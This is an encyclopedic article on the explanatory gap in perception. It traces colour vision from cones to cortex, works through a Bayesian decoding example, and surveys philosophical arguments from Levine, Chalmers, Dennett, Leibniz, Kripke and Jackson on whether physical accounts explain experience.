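# The explanatory gap between neural encoding and perceptual experience

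## What a complete account of perception would explain

Perception is how an animal takes in its surroundings through its senses. Neuroscientists describe it as a chain of physical events from a stimulus, such as light or air vibrations, through sense organs and nerves to the brain and on to behaviour. Perceiving is also an experience. Red looks a certain way to the person who sees it, and the physical description seems to leave open why it looks that way, or any way at all. Philosophers call this apparent shortfall the explanatory gap, a term from a 1983 paper by Joseph Levine. It is close to what David Chalmers later called the hard problem, the question of why any experience accompanies physical processing.

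Some philosophers take the gap as a sign that the mind is not wholly material. Others attribute it to human concepts or to unfinished science. They disagree about how much the physical account already explains and what would complete it.

### From the tomato to the word "red"

A ripe tomato in daylight absorbs most of the short-wavelength light and reflects much of the long-wavelength light. The reflected light reaches three types of cone cell in the retina, L, M and S, which are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths respectively. Each type responds to a broad stretch of the spectrum, so, as *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision* points out, a given level of activity in one cone could come from almost any combination of wavelength and intensity. A single cone therefore cannot register wavelength, and the visual system has to compare the responses of different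 cone types to determine colour.

Two lights with different spectra look the same if they drive the three cone types equally, and every colour screen and printer relies on this. The M cones' sensitivity overlaps completely with that of the L and S cones, so no ordinary light excites M cones alone. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, got round this by aiming pulses of laser light at individual cones. They mapped a patch of one to two thousand cones in each subject's retina and tracked the eye's movements to keep the pulses on target. By their estimate, two-thirds of the light that the cones captured still went to neighbouring cells. Even so, when they aimed at the M cones only, subjects saw a blue-green of unprecedented saturation, which the team named "olo", and every subject had to dilute it with white before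 it matched the purest spectral light. With one laser that ordinarily looks green, the team produced hues from orange to blue-green. When they deliberately aimed the pulses two cones off target, subjects saw the laser's ordinary colour. The colour people see therefore depends on the pattern of activity across the cones, not on the wavelength of the light as such.

Retinal ganglion cells respond to differences between the L, M and S cones and pass their signals to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between eye and cortex. *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* gives the standard outline, in which magnocellular cells there respond to luminance, the sum of the L and M signals. Parvocellular cells respond mainly to the difference between L and M, and koniocellular cells to the difference between S and the sum of L and M. A tomato raises the L-minus-M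 signal well above its level for a grey surface. In the primary visual cortex, V1, most colour-selective cells respond best to directions between these axes, so the cortex has begun to mix the signals. The imaging study *Cone opponent functional domains in primary visual cortex combine signals for color* found that small domains in V1 combine the two cone-opponent signals by rules that earlier researchers had worked out from people's colour judgments, and that the neurons' preferred hues form "pinwheels".

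The mixing may help explain why yellow takes up a narrow band of the rainbow and green a wide one, which the retina's axes leave unexplained. In *Asymmetries in hue percepts and early cortical color coding*, Macyczko, Kavcar and colleagues (2026) showed ten people striped patterns that varied in hue but not in contrast, and recorded electrical responses at the back of the head. The same step in hue, measured in cone-opponent terms, drew a larger response around yellow than around green, blue or magenta. The participants' matches showed a similar asymmetry, with a smaller step near yellow looking as large as a bigger one near green.

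At later stages of processing, brain activity also depends on the person's task. In *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance*, Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues (2026) had ten people in a brain scanner rate how much redness, yellowness, greenness or blueness a coloured spiral contained, by pressing one of four buttons from "none" to "all". In and around the visual area hV4, similar hues produced similar patterns of activity regardless of which colour people were asked to rate. In frontal and parietal regions, the patterns depended on both the hue and the question. Motor areas then produce the response, such as pressing a button or saying "red".

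The whole sequence consists of light, electrical and chemical activity, and movement. Researchers learn how the tomato looks to a subject only when the subject matches, rates or names its colour. They then search the earlier steps in the sequence for activity that varies with those judgments. When some activity regularly accompanies a particular experience, they call it a neural correlate of that experience.

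Studies disagree on how early in the cortex the correlate of colour lies. The imaging study of V1 places the start of colour appearance there. *The representation of object concepts across the brain* points instead to the next areas along, V2, V3 and V4, and its evidence shows how indirect the inference from neural response to experience can be. People sometimes see a tinge of colour in a colourless picture of something that has a typical colour. The researchers therefore showed monkeys colourless shapes, some of which the animals associated with a colour. V2, V3 and V4 responded more strongly to those shapes, but V1 did not. The monkeys were rewarded only for keeping their eyes on the screen, not for reporting what they saw, so the researchers had to assume from human reports that the shapes looked tinged to them.

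### Encoding and decoding

Neural encoding is the dependence of neural activity on a stimulus. Neuroscientists write it as p(r | s), the probability of a response r given a stimulus s. It has to be a probability because retinal cells produce a different pattern of spikes each time the same stimulus appears, as *Role of correlations in population coding* (2011) explains. Neural decoding goes from the activity back to the stimulus and has the form p(s | r). In an ordinary sensory experiment encoding thus follows the direction of causation, from world to brain, while decoding runs against it, a difference that *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* stresses. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

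p(s | r) = p(r | s) × p(s) / p(r)

Here p(s) is the probability of the stimulus before anyone has looked at the response, and p(r) is the overall probability of the response.

The usual encoding model gives each neuron an average spike count for each stimulus and assumes the actual count follows a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events occurring at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the probability of r spikes is λʳe^(−λ) / r!. *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations* (2012) describes this model as the conventional starting point, and *Hyperbolic Neural Population Geometry Benefits Computation* (2026) still starts from it.

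Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes on average in a short interval when the tomato is red, and 5 when it is green. On one occasion it fires 12. The Poisson formula gives that count a probability of 0.0176 for a red tomato and 0.0034 for a green one. If red and green tomatoes are equally common, the probability that this one is red is 0.0176 / (0.0176 + 0.0034), or about 0.84. Most counts are less ambiguous than 12, which lies between the two averages. Over many trials, an experimenter who recorded only this neuron and guessed "red" at 11 spikes or more and "green" otherwise would be right nearly 99 per cent of the time.

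The 0.84 is the probability that the tomato is red. To calculate it, an experimenter must know both averages and how common red tomatoes are. If nine tomatoes in ten were green, the same 12 spikes would give a probability of only 0.36, though nothing in the neuron would have changed. How the tomato looks to anyone is not part of the calculation. The same calculation would apply to a photon counter behind a red filter if its averages were also 20 and 5, and few people suppose that a photon counter sees red.

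An experimenter can also decode a person's report, such as "it is red", instead of the stimulus. That comes closer to experience, but it still assumes the report is accurate, and often there is no report to decode. In *Gamma oscillations provide a stable geometric scaffold for color representation*, Li, Hasegawa and Tanigawa (2026) used electrodes over the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway, to decode which of three colours two macaques were looking at while the animals did nothing but watch.

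Decoding also doesn't show whether the brain uses the information an experimenter can extract. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, describe a person who looks at an apple and decides whether to eat it. Activity can spill over from a region that registers ripeness into another that plays no part in the decision, and researchers can then decode ripeness from both. To show use, they have to intervene. For instance, when they stimulate motion-sensitive neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, the animal's reports of which way things are moving shift towards the direction to which those neurons respond most strongly. This is much better evidence than a correlation, but it is still evidence about behaviour. The diagram that Pohl and colleagues draw includes the apple's ripeness, its other features, the neural response and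 the decision to eat, but not how the apple looks. That omission is reasonable because their subject is representation, but it means that a finished theory of representation in their sense could still fail to close the explanatory gap.

In *Neural coding* (2019), the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that "decode" literally describes what an experimenter does and applies to the brain only as a metaphor, since the brain does not turn its own activity back into facts about objects such as tomatoes. His objection holds against loose talk of brains reading their own codes. It has less force where "decoding" means only that later neurons respond to some feature of earlier neurons' activity, which is a causal claim that an experiment can test.

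### The main positions

Phenomenal character is what it is like for a subject to have an experience, such as the way red looks or ammonia smells. The positions differ over how phenomenal character relates to events in the brain.

Physicalism, also called materialism, is the view that everything, including experience, is physical or follows from the physical facts. A physicalist need not think that the language of physics can replace every other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* gives the example of hurricanes. No description in physics can replace the word "hurricane", because hurricanes differ in their detailed make-up, yet each one is nothing more than atoms behaving in a certain way. Physicalists think that seeing red is likewise nothing more than a physical process, even if no description in physics can replace the words "seeing red".

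Property dualists hold that physical things such as brains also have non-physical experiential properties, so a full list of the physical properties of a person's brain would omit how red looks to that person. Most of them think that psychophysical laws link physical states to experiences, and that these are basic laws of nature that nobody could derive from physics. The philosopher Herbert Feigl called such laws "nomological danglers" because they are brute facts that hang off the integrated body of physical law.

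Substance dualism goes further and holds that the mind is a non-material thing distinct from the body. In Descartes' version, matter is essentially extended in space and mind essentially thinks. A property dualist can still say that the brain, or the whole animal, sees the tomato. For Descartes, the non-material mind sees it, but depends on the brain for information about it.

### Three senses of "complete"

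An account of perception is predictively complete if it predicts every experience, explanatorily complete if it makes each one intelligible, and ontologically complete if it leaves out nothing that exists. An account can be complete in one of these ways without being complete in the others.

A perfected science of neural correlates might pair every brain state with an experience, without error, and still give no reason for the pairings. Tide tables were similar, since pilots used them successfully for centuries before Newton explained tides by the moon's gravity. Present science is a long way from a complete list of such pairings. The theory of cone responses did predict that stimulating M cones alone would produce a colour outside the natural range, and the colour matches of Fong and colleagues supported this, but the team had to ask people what they would call the colour.

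Ontological completeness is in one way easier to achieve than explanatory completeness. If physicalism is true, a full inventory of the physical world includes everything, even the look of red, but it explains very little. A list of the position of every atom in a storm at noon leaves out no part of the storm, yet a forecaster could not learn from the list alone why the storm later turned north. An explanation can also succeed without a full inventory. Ray geometry explains why a lens turns an image upside down without mentioning the electrons in the glass.

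These distinctions matter because an author may show that an account is incomplete in one sense and then claim that it is incomplete in another. The philosopher C. D. Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who knows all the chemistry of ammonia and the whole neurobiology of smell but, Broad held, still could not predict what ammonia smells like. *Neurobiological emergentism* (Feinberg, 2025) retells the story and gives a physicalist answer. Feinberg argues that experience emerges from sufficiently complex nervous systems by ordinary biological processes. This leaves an "experiential gap" between describing a brain and having its experiences, but he thinks science can fully explain that gap. He is right that the archangel's ignorance proves less than it may seem to. It would be unfair to fault a theory of smell because reading it doesn't let anyone smell ammonia, just as it would be unfair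 to fault a theory of digestion for not digesting food. But someone who already knows the smell can still ask why that brain state goes with that smell, and Feinberg himself treats this as a separate problem.

A property dualist can hold that an account of perception is complete in some senses but not in others. Neuroscience together with psychophysical laws might predict every experience, and an inventory that included experiential properties might leave nothing out, even if the laws themselves had no explanation. Neuroscience alone would then also be ontologically incomplete, because it would leave out the experiential properties.

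### The gap and the regress

One of the two tests for any position on perception is whether it closes the explanatory gap. A position passes if someone who understood everything it says exists could see why a perceiver's state has the phenomenal character it has. Predicting experiences reliably is not enough, and neither is merely asserting that the experience and the brain state are identical. A position that fails may still be true, since the obstacle could lie in human understanding.

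The other test is whether the account stops the inner-perceiver regress, the endless series that arises if perceiving an object requires perceiving something inner that stands for it. Brette argues that a code needs a reader, whose reading then needs explaining. The regress arises for a soul as much as for a region of cortex. If a non-material mind sees the tomato by perceiving what the brain has prepared for it, its perceiving needs explaining as much as the person's did. The two tests are independent. An account on which spikes simply cause other spikes until a hand moves has no inner reader and starts no regress, but it leaves the look of the tomato unexplained.

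## The explanatory gap in colour vision

Scientists have explained many things that once seemed baffling, so anyone who thinks colour experience is different needs an argument. Levine supplied one in 1983 by comparing two statements, "heat is the motion of molecules" and "pain is the firing of C-fibres". C-fibres are nerve fibres that respond to injury, but *Closing the Gap on Pain* (Polger and Sufka, 2004) points out that philosophers mostly use the name as a placeholder for whatever neural process turns out to go with pain.

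### Heat, pain and colour

Before anyone knew about molecules, people thought of heat as whatever expands the mercury in a thermometer, makes some gases rise and feels warm to the touch. In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) argues that our ordinary notion of heat consists entirely of a causal role like this, so once physics and chemistry show how moving molecules play that role, nothing about heat is left to explain. He accepts that the theory does not explain why heat feels warm, but he treats that feeling as part of the problem of experience rather than a defect in the theory of heat.

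Pain has a causal role too. A pin pierces the skin and excites nerve endings, which excite C-fibres, which trigger the movements that pull the hand away. Levine accepts that identifying pain with the firing of C-fibres explains a good deal, since it shows how this happens. But the concept of pain also includes how pain feels. Nothing about C-fibres seems to explain why their firing feels that way rather than some other way, so the identification leaves the feeling as "merely a brute fact".

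Levine makes the same argument about colour vision. Let R be the whole physical story of what happens when someone sees red, from the cones to the cortex, and let G be the story for green. The differences between R and G explain how people sort ripe McIntosh apples from cucumbers. Levine claims that they do not explain why the apples look red and the cucumbers green, rather than the reverse. As evidence, he says we can just as easily imagine G underlying the experience that in fact goes with R.

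Functionalists identify a mental state with its causal role, whatever the state is made of. Levine thinks this doesn't close the explanatory gap, because one can still ask why a state with the causal role of pain should feel the way pain does. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined the population of China acting out the functional description of a mind in pain. It seems possible that the nation would satisfy the description without feeling pain.

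Levine (1993), in *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, made the argument's standard of explanation more explicit, using the boiling of water as his model. As water gets hotter, more of the molecules near its surface move fast enough to escape the attraction of their neighbours. When the pressure of the escaping vapour equals that of the atmosphere, bubbles form and the water boils. Levine says that someone who grasped the full explanation could not conceive of H₂O failing to boil at 212°F at sea level while the rest of chemistry stayed the same. But however detailed the neural explanation of seeing red becomes, people can still coherently imagine all the same neural processes happening without the experience.

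The two cases also differ in what one can conceive. One can conceive of another substance that behaves like water, but not of H₂O that doesn't. With pain, one can conceive of both the feeling without the C-fibres and the C-fibres without the feeling.

Levine traces the difference to our concepts. To explain why water is colourless, scientists first have to restate "colourless" in terms of what a substance does to light. They can then use chemistry to show why water does this. The same method works for the redness of a tomato's skin if that redness is a tendency to reflect long wavelengths. It fails for the way red looks, because people identify the look by the look itself rather than by its causes and effects. Levine admits that he has no theory of concepts that would fully support this account.

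The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Inverted Qualia* reduces Levine's 1983 argument to two premises. The first is that if a physical theory explains why apples and cucumbers look as they do, nobody can imagine the theory being true while their looks are swapped. The second is that people can imagine this swap under any physical theory. It follows that no physical theory explains the looks. C. L. Hardin, a philosopher who works on colour science, gives reasons to doubt the second premise. More critics, including Block and Robert Stalnaker, reject the first, and Levine later gave it up too, while defending the gap with a more complicated argument.

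The critics have a point, since a doctor can explain a patient's cancer by decades of smoking even though many smokers never get cancer. But smoking at least makes cancer more likely, while R gives us no more reason to expect the red look than the green one unless we have already found out which look goes with R.

### C-fibres or D-valves

Levine draws the corollary that even if pain is a physical state, nobody can tell which one. Suppose we meet aliens with hydraulic nervous systems, in which "D-valves" open when the body is injured. The aliens wince, complain and avoid pins. Pain might be the firing of C-fibres, in which case the aliens feel no pain. Or it might be a broader state that consists of either C-fibres firing or D-valves opening. Humans have no D-valves, so both hypotheses fit all observations of humans equally well. The aliens' complaints do not settle the question, because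 the aliens would complain whether or not their state felt like ours.

If we knew which property of C-fibre firing made it hurt, we could check whether D-valves had it too. Without that knowledge, we cannot say how similar to a human brain another system must be to share our experiences. Macaque researchers face a mild version of this problem when they assume from human reports that a colourless shape looks tinged with colour to a monkey. The assumption is reasonable because the two visual systems are so alike, but we have no theory of how alike they have to be.

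Polger and Sufka are more optimistic. They argue that scientists justify identity claims by fitting them into a wider theory, and that nobody who accepts atomic theory can still wonder whether gold is the element with atomic number 79. If neuroscience justified identifying an experience with a brain process, there would be no further question of why the two occur together, because they would be the same thing. They concede that neuroscience does not yet have a background theory comparable to atomic theory.

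Chalmers (1997) had already objected to a similar proposal from Tom Clark and Valerie Hardcastle, arguing in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* that identities "have to be earned". Biologists earned the identity of genes with DNA by showing that DNA stores and transmits hereditary traits, which is roughly all it takes to be a gene. Nobody has similarly shown that some neural process has everything it takes to be the look of red. Polger and Sufka may be right that such identities are true, but to close the gap their background theory would have to explain why a particular process is that look, and they have not yet supplied that explanation.

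Levine also considers the objection that the link between C-fibres and pain may be a brute fact, just as physicists accept the value of the gravitational constant as one because no basic law yields it. He replies that the constant belongs to the most basic level of nature, whereas experience occurs only in highly organised systems. He takes materialism to imply that whatever happens in such systems can be understood from lower-level mechanisms. On this view, a brute fact about brains would be as odd as one about car engines. This reply works only against materialists, since a property dualist can accept the link as a basic psychophysical law. It would be strange, though, for a basic law to apply only to things as complicated as brains.

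Levine insists that none of this shows materialism is false. Saul Kripke had used much the same intuition about pain to argue that mind-brain identities are untrue, and Levine deliberately drew the weaker conclusion that they leave something unexplained. In his 1993 paper, he says a theory can "leave out" experience either by being unable to refer to it or by referring to it without explaining it. He accuses physicalism only of the second, so in his view it may cover everything that exists and still not explain experience.

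### A toy inversion

A simplified example shows what a physical account of colour vision settles and what it leaves open. Suppose the visual system reduces each surface to one opponent signal, the L-minus-M difference relative to grey. A tomato gives +0.4, a grey card 0 and a lettuce −0.4. To Ann, surfaces with positive signals look reddish and those with negative signals look greenish, while for Ben it is the other way round.

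| Object | Signal in both brains | Look for Ann | Look for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | +0.4 | Red | Green |
| Grey card | 0 | Grey | Grey |
| Lettuce | −0.4 | Green | Red |

The exchange doesn't change any of the signals, so the differences between them stay the same. The signals for the tomato and the lettuce each differ from the card's by 0.4, and from each other by 0.8. Ann and Ben both learned the word "red" from things like tomatoes, so both use it for signals well above zero. Both easily tell the tomato from the lettuce, and both place grey midway between them.

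The signals restrict how things can look. Three looks can be paired with three signals in six ways. If larger differences in signal must go with larger differences in look, grey must go with 0, because grey is between red and green and 0 is between the other two signals. That condition excludes every pairing except Ann's and Ben's, and the signals are equally consistent with both. If other looks are allowed, yellow and blue could replace red and green and still satisfy the condition.

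John Locke described a similar case in 1689. He supposed that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produced in another's, and vice versa. Each man would call the violet "blue" and the marigold "yellow", and neither could ever discover the difference. Locke thought that people's ideas were probably much alike and that the question was of little use.

Human colour space is less symmetrical than the toy model, so such an exchange might show up in someone's behaviour. Block and others reply that one can imagine creatures whose colour space is symmetrical. Levine's argument requires only that the exchange be imaginable, not that it be possible. As a physicalist, he denies that two physically identical people could differ in this way.

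Colour vision does differ slightly between people. When Leo Hurvich and colleagues tested 50 people in 1968, the wavelength that looked pure green, with no hint of blue or yellow, varied from 490 to 520 nanometres. These differences showed up in people's answers, and differences in the lenses and light-sensitive pigments of their eyes help to explain them. A physical account works well for such variation. Ann and Ben are a harder case because they do not differ physically at all.

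The logical positivists regarded claims of undetectable inversion as meaningless because they held that a claim has meaning only if some observation could test it. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker answered them with a case of Wittgenstein's in which a man's colour experience changes during his life. The man wakes up and complains that red things look blue to him and blue things red. People would understand him and could test what he said. He then learns to apply the colour words normally again but remembers how coal fires used to look, and later he loses that memory. He now behaves as he would have if he had lost the memory without any inversion, yet coal fires still look blue to him. Shoemaker argued that if someone can be in that condition in middle age, someone could be in it from birth.

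Daniel Dennett and others doubt the later stages of this story. Once the man uses colour words without effort and notices nothing odd, fires may look red to him again. Even if he thinks he remembers a change, he may be misremembering. The story doesn't rule this out, but it does at least answer the charge of meaninglessness, because the man's first complaint makes sense.

### Why any experience, and why this one?

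The case of Ann and Ben raises the question of why a signal of +0.4 goes with one colour appearance and not another. Cal, an imaginary person, has the same signals and says the same words but has no experience at all. His case raises the hard problem of why there is any colour appearance in the first place.

Answering one of these questions need not answer the other. If researchers proved that the full human colour space had no symmetries, so that only one pairing of looks with signals preserved all the relations among them, they would have explained why tomatoes look red rather than green, given that tomatoes look some way. Cal would still be as easy to imagine as before. A theory showing that every system with a certain kind of memory must have experiences would rule out Cal, but it would leave open whether those experiences were like Ann's or Ben's. Levine's example of apples and cucumbers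 concerns why things look one way rather than another, but by 2001 he regarded creatures like Cal as the main sign of the gap.

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) argues that Ann and Ben are conceivable but that the laws of nature rule them out. He imagines a switch in a person's brain between a small circuit of neurons and a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job. If the two circuits went with different colour experiences, flipping the switch would change how everything looked, but the person could not notice, since their every thought and word would stay the same. Chalmers finds this too implausible and concludes that systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences. For him, the conceivability of an inversion shows only that the physical account does not by itself entail how things look, without showing that inversions occur.

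### Structure and function

Levine compared particular identities, whereas Chalmers (1995) offers a general reason why no physical account could ever close the gap. He first separates the "easy" problems of consciousness from the hard one. The easy problems include how people discriminate between stimuli, integrate information, focus attention and report their own mental states. They may take a century or two to solve, but each is about how a function is performed, where "function" broadly means a causal role in producing behaviour. Explaining a function only requires finding a mechanism that performs it and showing how that mechanism works.

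Chalmers illustrates the contrast with genes. Someone who accepted that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but complained that nobody had explained how it was a gene, would be misunderstanding the word "gene". But one can accept a full account of how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports information and still ask, without a similar misunderstanding, why an experience accompanies these processes.

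Chalmers tests the point on two theories that were prominent at the time. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that brain oscillations at 35 to 75 hertz are the basis of consciousness. The oscillations might bind an object's colour and shape together and hold them in working memory. Bernard Baars proposed a "global workspace" that broadcasts selected information to many specialised processes in the brain. Either theory might explain how a person can report that the tomato is red and round, but neither explains why binding or broadcasting should come with an experience. Chalmers makes the same objection to theories that add quantum mechanics or chaotic dynamics, since these would at most reveal new ways for the brain to perform its functions.

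The general argument runs as follows:

1. Physical accounts describe structures and the way those structures change over time.
2. From such descriptions one can derive only further facts about structure and function.
3. The fact that someone has an experience is not merely a fact about structure or function.
4. So no purely physical account can explain why someone has an experience.

Neuroscience can explain a good deal about colour vision even if the explanatory gap argument is correct. Chalmers notes that phenomenal colours vary along three dimensions (hue, saturation and intensity) and that the visual system analyses light along three axes. If the structure of experience is assumed to match the structure of the processing, the three axes explain the three dimensions. But this assumption does not follow from neuroscience, and it presupposes that colours look some way. Chalmers adds that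 the intrinsic nature of a red sensation goes beyond any structural description, and he cites as evidence that the idea of inverted colour experiences is intelligible.

Defenders of a structural account of experience reject this last step. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) sets out a programme for identifying experiences with structures internal to a physical system, in the hope of showing that "all quality is structure". The programme begins with the experience of space, time and objects, whose parts people can pick out by introspection. If the identification succeeds there, the next step is to extend it to experiences such as colours, which seem to have no parts and which the paper calls the hardest case. The toy example suggests why colours are hard. A hidden structure within the red look might distinguish it from the green one even where their relations to other looks are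 the same. But success with space would be only indirect evidence that colours have such structure, and one could still ask why anything with that structure is an experience.

Chalmers denies that his argument rests on ignorance. He wrote in 1997 that "We don't know" and "I can't imagine" play no part in it. This is fair insofar as the argument doesn't assume that neuroscientists will fail to find some mechanism. But it does rely on the claim that any physical process could coherently occur without experience, and a critic can ask how he knows this about processes that nobody has described yet. He has to answer that any new description would only add more structure and function. His argument therefore depends on the third step, which his strongest opponents deny.

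### Leibniz's mill

The idea that inspecting every part of a perceiving machine would not explain its perception goes back at least to Leibniz's *Monadology*, which he began in 1714. Leibniz imagines enlarging a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, keeping its proportions the same, until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find "only parts that work upon one another" and nothing to explain a perception.

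An easy reply to the passage is that a visitor to an enlarged calculator would also see only moving parts, and might not realise that they were adding numbers. People often fail to see what a mechanism does because they look at the pieces without understanding how they work together. Chalmers's version avoids this reply because he grants the visitor a complete understanding of what the machine does, including how it sorts tomatoes from lettuces and why it says "red". He then asks whether this understanding would reveal why the machine has an experience, if it has one.

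Scholars disagree about what Leibniz's argument was, and *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* surveys three interpretations and adds a fourth. Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, finds two different arguments in texts that predate the *Monadology*. In a 1702 letter to the philosopher Pierre Bayle, Leibniz defines perception as the expression of many things in one simple thing. A brain has parts, so by that definition it cannot perceive, but no materialist would have accepted the definition. In the *New Essays*, he argues that nobody can conceive of shapes and motions producing thought, so matter cannot think by its own nature. Duncan reads the *Monadology* passage as an argument of this second kind, which would make Leibniz a forerunner of Levine.

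The resemblance has limits. Leibniz used "perception" more broadly than "experience", since he believed in perceptions of which nobody is aware. He also concluded from the failure of mechanical explanation that perception belongs to a simple substance without parts. Levine would not draw that conclusion, and it does not close the gap. Leibniz held that such a substance contains only perceptions and their changes, so it has no inner workings that could explain why a perception has its particular character.

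In the letter to Bayle, Leibniz also says that a trace in the brain could be no more accurate than an image in a mirror, and that the accuracy of the image does not make the mirror perceive anything. As with the photon counter, accurate information about a colour is not enough for an experience of it.

### The comparison with life

Vitalists once held that life, too, could not be explained by any arrangement of matter without some further principle or "vital spirit", but biology has since done without one. Dennett (1996), in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, invents a vitalist who tells molecular biologists that reproduction, growth, metabolism and the like are only the "easy problems" of life. Biologists would rightly ignore anyone who said that life itself still needed explaining once these were understood, and Dennett thinks Chalmers's division of the problems of consciousness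 is just as misleading.

Chalmers replies that the vitalists doubted whether a physical mechanism could perform functions as remarkable as reproduction and adaptation. That doubt disappeared when biochemists showed how such mechanisms work. He sees experience as a different case because he already grants that physical mechanisms perform all the functions. He also points out that vitalists introduced the vital spirit to explain what living things do, so biologists could drop it when they had a better explanation. The look of red, by contrast, is one of the things a theory of perception has to explain, rather than a theory introduced to explain something else.

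He says much the same about heat and light. Whatever the theory of either seems to leave out is an experience, such as the feeling of warmth or what it is like to see. Physicists could reasonably set those experiences aside while they worked on molecules and electromagnetic waves, but a theory of experience has to explain them.

This reply defeats the simple argument that science will succeed because it always has before, but it does not settle whether the analogy with vitalism holds. Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, defends the analogy against Chalmers and urges scepticism about his argument. Polger and Sufka observe that biologists still have no complete mechanistic explanation of life. If a sketch of the mechanism is enough to dispel the mystery there, they see no reason to demand more for consciousness. Chalmers can answer that a sketch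 suffices for life because everyone can see that the finished explanation would be an account of how molecules perform certain functions. Whether a similar sketch could suffice for the look of red depends on whether the look is itself a matter of function.

Dennett says that when he examines his own experience, he finds only reactions and abilities to explain, and that nothing is left if one subtracts these functions. Chalmers answers with an analogy from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. Subtracting the hue from a colour may leave nothing of its look, but the colour is not only hue, since it also has saturation and brightness. Similarly, experience might depend on function without being only function. The analogy reveals a flaw in the subtraction argument, but it does not show that Dennett's conclusion is wrong.

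Chalmers also reports that in his informal surveys most people say that something beyond the functions needs explaining. That puts the burden of proof on Dennett, but a widespread conviction can be mistaken. Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, calls the hard problem "a chimera" and proposes that scientists study what happens after some content reaches consciousness, including how the brain produces people's mistaken convictions about it. A person's conviction that the red look is more than a function affects what that person says and does, and explaining those effects is an easy problem by Chalmers's own classification.

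## Whether the gap shows that physicalism is false

Levine thought that physicalism could be true even if it never explained why red looks the way it does. Three well-known arguments go further and conclude that experience is not physical. Each starts from something that people seem unable to know, or able to conceive. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, describes what they have in common using P for the complete physical truth about the universe and Q for a truth about experience, such as that someone is seeing red. If nobody could work out Q from P by reasoning alone, there is an epistemic gap between them. If P could have been true without Q, there is also an ontological gap, and physicalism is false. A physicalist can accept the epistemic gap but must then deny that the ontological gap follows from it.

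### Kripke on pain and C-fibres

Saul Kripke gave his argument in lectures in 1970, which he later published as *Naming and Necessity*. It rests on a claim about identity. Cicero and Tully were the same Roman. People have to learn this, but it could not have been otherwise, because nobody can exist without himself. Kripke held that scientific identities are necessary in the same way, so if heat is the motion of molecules, there could not be heat without moving molecules. His argument about pain then runs roughly as follows:

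1. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, neither could exist without the other.
2. Each seems able to exist without the other.
3. An impression that something is possible is good evidence that it is, unless someone can explain the impression away.
4. The explanation that works for heat does not work for pain, and nobody has offered a better one.
5. So pain is not the firing of C-fibres.

It also seems possible for heat to have been something other than molecular motion. Kripke argued that people who think so are really imagining a world in which something else causes the sensation of warmth. Such a world is possible, but that other cause would not be heat, because the sensation is only how we identify heat. Pain is different because a state that feels exactly like pain is pain, so someone who imagines the feeling without C-fibres is imagining pain itself without them. In Kripke's comparison,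 God only had to set molecules moving to create heat, but after making C-fibres fire, he would still have had to make the firing feel like pain.

The argument moves from what people can conceive to what exists by treating the impression that pain and C-fibre firing could occur separately as evidence that they are distinct. Christopher Hill, developing a suggestion by Thomas Nagel, offers an explanation of that impression. We imagine C-fibres by picturing them from the outside, and we imagine pain by calling up something like the feeling. These are separate faculties, so we could use one without the other even if the pain and the firing were a single event. If Hill is right, we would have the impression whether or not pain and the firing were identical, so it is poor evidence against their identity. But his explanation gives no positive reason to think they are identical.

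### What Mary learns

Frank Jackson's argument, from 1982, concerns an imaginary scientist called Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned about the world from a black-and-white television. She knows everything physical about colour vision, including how light from the sky leads people to say "the sky is blue". One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* breaks the argument into five steps:

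1. Before her release, Mary has complete physical knowledge of human colour vision.
2. So she knows all the physical facts about it.
3. After her release, she gains knowledge about it that she did not have before.
4. So there are facts about it that she did not know before.
5. So some facts about colour vision are not physical.

Most physicalists who reply accept that Mary's knowledge is new in some sense but deny that she learns a new fact. The encyclopedia illustrates this with John, who is in Amsterdam but believes he is in Venice and has forgotten that he is John. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he finally realises "I am in Amsterdam", he gains knowledge he needed, but many philosophers would say that he has only come to know an old fact in a new way.

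A few philosophers object to an earlier step in the argument. Owen Flanagan distinguishes the claim that everything is physical from the claim that the language of physical science can express everything. If only the first claim is true, Mary could know everything her textbooks can express and still not know some physical facts. It is then hard to say what makes those facts physical. Daniel Stoljar argues that nobody has the complete physical knowledge that Mary has, so we cannot say what she could deduce from it.

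Dennett denies that Mary learns anything. He thinks she would know so much about her own reactions to colours that nobody could trick her with a blue banana. She might well pass that test. But if she passed by thinking "so this is what they call blue", her word "this" would express something she had not been able to think before. Passing would show that she can quickly connect the look of the colour with what her textbooks say, but not that she could have derived the look from them.

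### Abilities and information

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis argued that Mary gains abilities instead of information. On their view, knowing what seeing red is like is being able to recognise, remember and imagine the experience. No textbook can give her those abilities, just as no manual is enough to teach someone to ride a bicycle, and that does not make cycling non-physical. Lewis argued that if Mary gained information of a special phenomenal kind, physicalism would be false. He preferred the ability account because he thought it explained everything that such information would explain.

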